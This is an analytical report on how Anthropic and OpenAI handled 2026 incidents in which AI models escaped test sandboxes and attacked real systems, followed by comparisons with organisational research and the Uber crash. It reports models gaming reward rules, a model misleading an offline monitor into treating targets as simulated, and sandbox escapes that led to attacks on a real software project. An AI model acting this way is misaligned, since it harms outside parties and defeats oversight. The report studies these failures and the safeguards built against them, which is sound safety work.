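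| April | The company freezes changes to its training environments, starts a company-wide security effort and reassigns engineers. Another break-in goes unnoticed |
| Early summer | Most of the reassigned teams finish their security work |
| July 23 | Staff begin reviewing old tests and stop all hacking evaluations |
| August 31 | Hacking evaluations and most RL training are running again |
| September 9 | The company publishes its full analysis, including the January break-in |

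The April dates come from a post that Anthropic published on August 31, when it had an interest in showing that it had acted early. One older record, the May 5 entry in Anthropic's safety roadmap, supports them. It says that Anthropic moved resources from ambitious security research to basic improvements, which is consistent with the company already concentrating on hardening its systems. The entry doesn't mention the engineers, so the August post is the only source for their number.

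### The April freeze

An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the rule that scores the result. If the scoring rule has a flaw, training can reward the model for cheating. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to its answers to get a reward meant for honesty.

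By spring, teams at Anthropic were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each, and staff could not keep up with filtering or fixing the problems. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

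In April the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month, but it did not stop all training. A hypothetical example shows why freezing only the changes could be enough to clear a review backlog. Suppose teams submit 120 new or altered environments a week and reviewers can check 100. After 20 weeks, 400 are waiting. Reviewers can clear all 400 during a four-week freeze, but if both rates then stay the same, the backlog returns to 400 after another 20 weeks. A freeze therefore has a lasting effect only if the company uses it to change the process.

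At Anthropic, one group rebuilt the software behind the training environments and set a common specification for tasks and rewards, while the people who had built each environment had to test and repair it. The company also rebuilt its review process and required a new certification for every repaired environment before it could enter another training run. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating.

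Re-certification reverses the burden of proof, much as OpenAI's 30-minute rule later did for alerts. An environment with a known fault stays out until somebody shows that it works, so nobody has to persuade others to keep it out. The 10% figure is harder to interpret, because it shows that the review found a lot but not how much it missed.

### One priority and a way back

The security effort started in early April and was separate from the freeze. Anthropic's security team directed the whole company towards hardening its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company gave three reasons: Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using far more autonomous agents, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it.

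About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work. As a result, computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have permanent access to customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

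Under this method, the centre chose a single goal and set the criteria for finishing, but delegated the repairs to the teams that knew each system. A clear priority also removes many small disputes, because a product manager who wants an engineer back has to show that the criteria are met instead of arguing that a feature is urgent.

People transferred in an emergency often drift back to their old jobs as soon as attention fades. Exit criteria address this problem and give teams a reason to finish. However, Anthropic has not published the criteria and reports only that "most" teams had met them by early summer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria were demanding, or whether anyone relaxed them for the teams that took longest. It is also unclear who gave the security team the power to override research. The chief executive presumably did, since few others could have enforced it.

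### What the effort missed

Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say whether this happened before or after the April overhaul. The company is tightening the conditions for dismissing a flag.

OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement on June 27, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and advised against stopping the test. The two companies had different procedures, but at both, a person found a harmless explanation for a concern raised by a monitor. Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. When Anthropic later ran its new offline monitors on the break-ins, they missed Mythos 5's because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

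The larger gap was in evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where Anthropic still relied mostly on spot checks afterwards. All the break-ins it found in its own review happened in tests that were built by one contractor and had an internet connection open by mistake. One occurred in April, the same month the company was tightening its own network.

A likely reason is that the April effort was organised around things Anthropic owned and wanted to protect, such as model weights and customer data. A test environment full of fictional companies contained nothing worth stealing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such an environment "may appear to be low-risk", but says the danger now comes from the agent itself.

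Later evidence fits this explanation. In autumn 2026 the security start-up Cathedral tested Anthropic's defences as part of an official bug bounty programme. Its researchers tried for several days to break through Anthropic's own well-protected software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack outside services that Anthropic relied on for sales, personnel and administration, and within 12 hours they were reading internal meeting transcripts and Slack messages, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, which relays a Washington Post report. They did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations. Anthropic says its monitoring had detected part of the activity and that it cut off access the same day. A single test is weak evidence, but it suggests that the hardening worked best on systems Anthropic ran itself.

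### What changed after July

The changes that followed the discovery of the break-ins were narrower than the April effort and dealt mostly with tests and training:

- **Evaluations:** Anthropic stopped all hacking evaluations on July 23. It restarted the internal ones fairly quickly and had resumed the external ones by August 31.
- **Training:** It paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.
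- **Automatic blocking:** A new classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- **Isolation:** The company moved high-risk internal hacking tests into stronger sandboxes. It also had its own models make further attempts to escape, a practice that dates from the development of Mythos Preview.
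- **Internal use:** It extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by agents, and started building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.
- **Outside testers:** Firms that test models with reduced safeguards must by default cut off internet access. Before a series of tests, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved at all. Prompts must state limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") and not as descriptions of the environment, which may be wrong.

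The rule about solvable tasks addresses an organisational mistake as much as a technical one. An agent that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another, as happened in two of the three cases disclosed in July. If somebody checks beforehand that the target is online, the agent has much less reason to look elsewhere.

In its posts of July 30 and August 31, Anthropic does not identify who ordered the pauses or approved the restarts. The company's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a say in development decisions, so that officer may have been involved, but Anthropic does not mention this in either post.

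### Routines, and solutions waiting for a problem

Organisations often answer a crisis with what they already know how to do, as the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders choose among options, but most of the options are routines that a department has already prepared and will carry out in its usual way. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise the sites from the air, although the operation depended on secrecy.

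*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, a 1972 paper by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, examines organisations with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and members who come and go. Its main example is universities. In the model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive separately, and which of them end up together depends heavily on timing and on who happens to be present. A solution is often somebody's existing project, and its supporters look for a problem it might solve.

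The three researchers tested the idea in a computer simulation where ten decision-makers faced 20 problems and ten occasions for a choice. The decision-makers often made choices that solved no problem, either because they decided before any problems were attached to the choice or because the problems had since been attached to another one. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, but the result is a useful warning about incidents, because a serious incident creates many occasions for decisions at once and everybody with an unfinished proposal has a reason to take part.

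Anthropic based several parts of its response on what it already had. Its released products already used classifiers to block forbidden hacking in real time, and after discovering the break-ins it built another one for tests. It also had a suitable outside reviewer in METR, which had been reviewing its risk reports since 2025 and had spent three weeks attacking its agent monitoring by March 2026. This doesn't count against the decisions, because when a few weeks matter, a tool people already know how to build is often better than an ideal one they would have to learn to build.

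Anthropic's explanation of the cause deserves more suspicion. On August 31, the company suggested that the break-ins were at least partly due to flawed RL environments, the problem it had spent the spring repairing. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved to the same degree.

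The experiment shows that bad environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in the July cases. Nine days later, the full analysis reported that Anthropic could find no single root cause for what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. This habit did not become more common during RL training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Bad environments may still explain the models' recklessness. But a company that has just overhauled its environments will find it easy to believe that they were the problem and that more of the same work will fix it.

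On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and admitted it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Fixing an operational failure would mean building better sandboxes, which the company could do within weeks. The revised diagnosis requires changing how models reason, and nobody yet has a reliable procedure for that.

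### Decentralised firms in the 2008–09 recession

If earlier structure matters, firms that were organised differently before a shock should fare differently after it. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Brian Lucking, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested this in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021). They asked whether firms do better in a downturn with central control, because headquarters can force through painful decisions, or with delegation, because local managers see quickly how conditions are changing.

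The study's main data came from 2006 interviews with managers of manufacturing firms in ten rich countries. Interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. A second set of data, on American plants, came from a US Census Bureau survey. Because the measures described firms before the recession, it could not have caused the differences in how they made decisions.

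The economists then looked at how badly the recession hit each industry, judging by the fall in exports and by whether its products were durable goods, which customers can put off buying. In simplified form, they estimated

growth = a × delegation + b × shock + c × (delegation × shock) + other factors.

They found that delegation was worth more where the shock was larger, which the last coefficient, c, measures. In the hardest-hit industries, firms that had delegated more before the recession did better than centralised ones, while in milder conditions delegation brought no clear advantage. In this equation, doubling the fall in a firm's industry doubles the part of delegation's benefit that comes from the shock. Industries with higher product turnover and more volatile share prices showed a similar pattern, which supports the idea that local knowledge becomes more valuable when conditions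 change fast.

Firms were not assigned their structures at random, so some other trait of decentralised firms could explain part of the result. The result remained when the economists tested rival explanations, such as managers' fear of bankruptcy. This is still the best evidence here that a structure chosen in advance affects how an organisation copes.

A recession is an imperfect match for a safety failure, for several reasons:

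- The study measures growth. A developer can grow quickly after an incident while remaining dangerous to other people.
- A plant manager who adapts well to falling demand helps the whole firm. A research team that keeps its run going may help itself at the expense of the company or the public, which is the kind of bias that makes delegation costly in Dessein's model.
- A recession comes from outside the firm. A safety incident may result from the very structure whose performance someone wants to judge.
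- Sales managers had months to adjust, whereas OpenAI's responders had hours.

A plant manager also usually understands customers better than headquarters does, but OpenAI's on-call staff in June may have lacked the knowledge they needed. The recession evidence is more relevant to the slower work after an incident, such as repairing hundreds of environments, than to the decision to stop.

### What earlier structure explains at Anthropic and OpenAI

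The two companies discovered their incidents in the same week of July and responded differently. Some of the differences have little to do with how the companies were organised.

| Difference | Explanation from earlier structure | Explanation from the type of incident | More convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rewrote its escalation rules, and Anthropic announced no comparable change | OpenAI's incident plan was broad and lacked specific triggers | OpenAI staff had seen warnings and let work continue, while Anthropic has reported no earlier warning | Type of incident |
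| Anthropic wrote detailed rules for outside testers | The April effort had left them out | Its models got out through a contractor's environment, OpenAI's through its own | Type of incident |
| OpenAI stopped a wide range of research work, and Anthropic mainly paused risky tests and environments | Anthropic had just reviewed its environments and could tell risky ones apart | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, while Anthropic's models acted alone | Unclear |
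| Anthropic's block acts before a person looks, while OpenAI's August rule relied on people | Anthropic already used automatic blocking in its products | None that is obvious | Earlier structure, though OpenAI has since built faster stops |
| Anthropic did not announce a new transfer of staff after July | It had already moved them in April | Its own security had not failed in these cases | Mostly earlier structure |

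The lack of a known warning at Anthropic is weak evidence that there was none, because the company had not answered Casar's question about whether anyone noticed unusual traffic before July 23. If someone did, Anthropic had the same reason as OpenAI to rewrite its escalation rules, and the first row of the table needs a different explanation.

Two facts could each explain why Anthropic's pause was narrower. It had spent April acquiring the kind of knowledge that a narrow stop requires, and its problem was simpler, since an open connection is easier to find and close than an unknown flaw in a package store that agents are already exploiting. There is even less evidence that OpenAI's merger of safety and research, which also came before its incident, affected what it chose to stop, because no published account connects the two.

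A better comparison would look at responses to similar incidents, and the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that involved the contractor Irregular might be similar enough. If the three companies published the dates they learned of those incidents, who decided what to pause, and what evidence they required before restarting, we could more confidently attribute differences in their responses to the companies themselves.

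### The promised analysis and the outside review

Anthropic delivered the analyses it had promised. In the September 9 analysis, it acknowledged that its own search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and the January break-in was among them. Preparing for an outside review had thus improved the internal one before any outside reviewer started work. The September 9 analysis also answered Casar's question of whether the three known incidents were the only ones, a week after he repeated it.

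The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a second, by Claude, found nothing else as severe. The search was far wider than July's, which covered 141,006 runs, but it relied on one of Anthropic's models to recognise misconduct by other models.

A separate analysis covered the test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. It came out on October 23, alongside the institute's own findings. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 started an attack on a real software project in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is evidence against blaming the test set-up alone, since the other models faced the same one.

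By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and employees may give it confidential information. As written, the terms are considerably broader than those of the review at OpenAI, which covered less than three weeks of events.

No report from that investigation appears to have been published by early November, when the first eight weeks would have ended. METR's *Updates* list, which runs to November 5, doesn't include one, but it also omits the published review of OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that no report came out.

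METR has published other work on Anthropic under varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing from the review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

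Six METR employees now have office space and company computers at Anthropic, with access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and they may publicly question any redaction, but they cannot see legally privileged information. If similar terms applied to an incident investigation, outside evaluators might not see some records of who knew what and who decided to restart, because those records may be privileged once lawyers are involved.

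## What does competition do to the response?

While one developer investigates an incident, its rivals can keep training, so each day of a pause hurts it more than it would hurt a company without competitors. Managers who promise an early release gain an advantage over colleagues who want more time, and executives have a reason to end emergency measures before new habits are established. BP and Boeing faced similar pressure over costs.

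But customers, employees, regulators and investors may also punish a developer they consider unsafe. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work, and both said they lost ground to competitors as a result. The evidence that they slowed down is fairly good, but almost everything known about the effect on their competitive position comes from the companies themselves.

### What slowing down costs

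A pause hurts a developer's competitive position more when its rivals are close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead, and would drop a company with a one-month lead into second place. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Nick Moës of The Future Society warns that if OpenAI keeps slowing down alone, it risks being "replaced by Anthropic".

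*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the token-by-token monitoring behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. On the same number of machines, a 60-day training run would take about 72 days. In August OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for RL runs on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Engineers may reduce the extra computing required, but for now a rival that skips such monitoring can do about a fifth more training on the same machines.

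Anthropic's clearest sacrifice is delaying pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next generation of models. On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

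Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" before the announcement, in the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. The company also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

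| Cost | Size, according to the company | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% extra computing | OpenAI has published only the estimate |
| OpenAI's September pause | "A real competitive cost" | OpenAI gives no amount |
| Anthropic holding back Mythos from February to June | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months | The lead is Amodei's own estimate |
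| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Misleading investors carries legal risk, but nobody outside saw the original schedule |

Anthropic may lose as much progress in a six-week training delay as it would have lost in 12 weeks a year earlier. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been the year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a developer can announce a delay and still be moving much faster than it was in 2025.

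There is no public evidence that a developer ended one of the 2026 pauses early because of a rival. An early restart would be hard to detect, since OpenAI had set no measurable standard for restarting. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expects the length of such pauses to depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

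### Who punishes an unsafe developer?

Employees probably have the most influence. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision by threatening to leave. Freedman argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, though Axios doesn't report their reasons. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter calling for government and industry to pace frontier development together.

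In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he uses this competition for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is his own experience. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that candidates may name such a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts people.

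Customers have shown much less sign of punishing developers. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Growth stalled in October and November. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the poor reception of the new model GPT-6.2, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The autumn pause might have weakened that model, but the report doesn't connect the two.

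The influence of investors is harder to judge. Both companies had begun the process of going public before the incidents came to light. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic submitted draft papers on June 1 and that OpenAI announced its own a week later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) explained at the time that they were hurrying because whoever listed first would have an advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent.

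Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised $81 billion. OpenAI had hoped to list in 2026 but is now aiming for the first half of 2027. The doubts that Exame describes are about OpenAI's finances, not its safety incidents. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so Tech Trenches could not tell how much of the rise was due to his essay. The rise shows at most that investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

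Ordinary shareholders also have limited power to hurry Anthropic. thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders collectively control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. They can therefore accept a delay that other investors dislike, but they could also resist investors who wanted more caution.

Regulators had done little by December that would change the calculation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could become expensive but was still undecided.

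### What the written rules say about rivals

In February 2026, months before that year's incidents became public, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause training. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training a model if the required safeguards were not ready, with a narrow exception if another developer had already created a similar danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 and said it would not hold back if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if only the careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.

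That argument has some force, but a company can nearly always find a rival close behind. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, although its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a clause for the case where another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

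- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If every developer followed the same clause, none could use it to drop below another. But they could all lower their standards to just above those of the least careful company, which might have almost no safeguards. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive.

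Both companies can still be more careful than their rules require. The clauses matter most when someone inside the company wants to continue and needs a justification, because "a rival is doing it" is already a valid reason under the policy.

### A model of the race

In a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how rivalry could affect safety in a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

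A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures how far the teams oppose each other's success. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any capability, even its own. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that adds a small amount of precaution, d, gains d/n, because it is safer whenever it wins. But its chance of winning falls by d/μ, and each lost victory costs it e × s, the difference between its own success and a rival's. The gain and the loss balance when

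s = μ ÷ (n × e),

or at full precaution if that is higher than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves their precautions, and so does doubling e.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x ÷ (1 + e(n − 1)), again up to 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader can choose a precaution level equal to the capability gap between it and the runner-up, divided by e. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake.

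With μ = 2, these formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' relative positions raises the risk in this example because a team that learns it is in a close race has a strong reason to cut corners. A team that learns it is well ahead can be more careful, but that doesn't offset the added risk in close races.

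These results depend on the parameter values. With μ = 1, two teams and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Adding teams can even lower the risk when e is close to 0 and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner among more teams is likely to be stronger and can take more precautions and still win.

### How well does the model fit the summer of 2026?

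OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work without a binding agreement. This is consistent with the model, which predicts that competitors will usually take some precautions but fewer than would be best for all of them. The pauses were short and partial, and both companies continued to release products.

Competition probably discourages safety less than it does in the model, because several of the model's assumptions fit AI developers less well. The model has one race and one choice of precautions, whereas developers release new AI systems every few months and can change course after a warning. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but they can also help a developer keep staff or avoid selling a system that deceives its users.

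The model may understate the problem for smaller incidents. In it, a disaster hurts every competitor equally, so each has some reason to prevent one. But the intrusions of 2026 mainly harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face and Services Australia, whose losses do not appear in any competitor's payoff.

A single value of e is also too simple. Employees of four rival companies signed the same letter, which suggests that many of them do not consider a competitor's success a disaster. But Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the model's terms, he assigns a low e to American competitors and a much higher one to China. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which leaves limited room for caution if that race matters most to him.

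Developers can learn a lot about each other's capabilities from released models, but they know much less about each other's precautions. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Anthropic did not disclose until the end of August that it had paused some training too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards.

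Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result concerns knowledge of capabilities. Reliable information about precautions could have the opposite effect, because a developer is more likely to continue a pause if it can see that its rivals have paused too.

### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei asked Congress on November 30 for a law with five elements. Developers would have to:

1. assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents
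2. submit to tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with authorities able to block a release
3. admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's
4. wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones
5. stop training or deployment at set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved enough

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* summarises most of these. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies use compliance to protect themselves from lawsuits.

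The race model gives a good argument for making such rules binding, because every team gains if all of them comply, but each can gain more by secretly breaking the rules. With e = 1 and μ = 2, five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability each choose a precaution level of 0.4 and have an expected payoff of 0.08. If all five agreed to take full precautions, each would still win one time in five, and its payoff would rise to 0.20. But if one team then secretly cut its precautions to 0.7, its chance of winning would rise to 35% and its payoff to about 0.25.

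A law would also spare developers the risk of breaching competition rules by privately agreeing with competitors to slow down. Critics of Amodei's earlier proposals worried that tighter regulation would favour established companies. That concern is serious for a law based largely on one such company's practices, though limiting the law to the most capable models would help smaller firms.

Anthropic has started with a much shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. thezvi reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic intended to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort and would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. The waiting period therefore goes slightly beyond what Anthropic had told investors.

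Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Over those six generations, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while the proposed legal wait would add about 12 to 18 months if a regulator could enforce it.

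Enforcement would depend on what counts as "significantly more capable" and on the line between capability and safety research. Anthropic draws that line itself for its waiting period. thezvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that lawmakers can specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game.

OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability thresholds a few hours after Amodei's essay. The company favours locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next tokens, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

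Perplexity is convenient because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve. But the result depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Infocom, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but outsiders cannot verify the figures, which come from its internal code.

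Publishing this progress could also have the effect that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman feared if it showed rivals that they were closer than they had thought. It might be safer to give detailed capability results only to a regulator or independent evaluators, who could then publicly confirm when each developer's pause began, what it covered and when it ended.

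## What happened after incidents at Uber, Cruise and Microsoft?

Uber, Microsoft and the robotaxi company Cruise all reorganised after serious failures. Uber's self-driving unit created a safety department, Cruise replaced most of the leaders involved, and Microsoft put security officers in its product divisions. Cruise's owner and Uber both gave up building robotaxis before anyone could tell whether the changes would last. Microsoft has kept its programme going for longer, but most of the evidence that it works comes from Microsoft itself.

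Investigators of these cases could ask what staff had known and decided, which METR and Redwood's terms at OpenAI did not cover. The main source on Uber is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The main source on Microsoft is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel with members from industry. The board interviewed 20 organisations.

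The Cruise evidence is less independent because it comes from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM). The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview the officials who accused Cruise of withholding information. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with a California regulator.

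### Uber: nobody's only job was safety

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The car's operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

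Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible for that as well as for running the tests. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there.

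Uber already had much of the information it needed. Its operators often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained for this. Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

Cameras in the cars also filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless somebody had reported a possible violation. In roughly the ten months before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Nobody had reported the Tempe operator, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos.

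Spot checks can easily miss repeated misconduct if they cover only a few trips. Suppose a hypothetical operator uses her phone on one trip in ten, and supervisors review a random 1% of trips. Over 100 trips, they have about a 10% chance of catching her. If they reviewed 10% of trips, the chance would be about 63%. AI developers have the same problem when they record everything their agents do but check only a sample.

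Several of Uber's decisions looked more reasonable separately than together:

- Engineers switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because its radar could interfere with Uber's.
- Uber's own software waited one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It would not brake hard at all if that could only soften a crash, not prevent it.
- In autumn 2017, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

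Each decision made safety depend more on the remaining operator. Each team could reasonably think another safeguard was still in place, but a safety manager with authority over both engineering and operations might have noticed the growing dependence.

Uber stopped testing on public roads at all its centres the day after the crash. It conducted an internal review, commissioned an external one, and resumed testing nine months later with a different structure. A new safety department, led by an experienced safety manager from outside the company, took over operational safety and training from the operations department. The operational safety and training teams were now independent of the people developing and testing the cars.

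Other responsibilities stayed with frontline staff. Each car again had two operators. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Any employee could raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. This gave them less authority than the crew of an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking person on deck can suspend flying without asking permission.

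Uber also limited the restart, testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. A car at 25 mph has about 31% of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, so a failure would probably do less harm. AI developers could similarly restart with fewer agents and shorter runs, though slowing an agent down would not necessarily make it less harmful.

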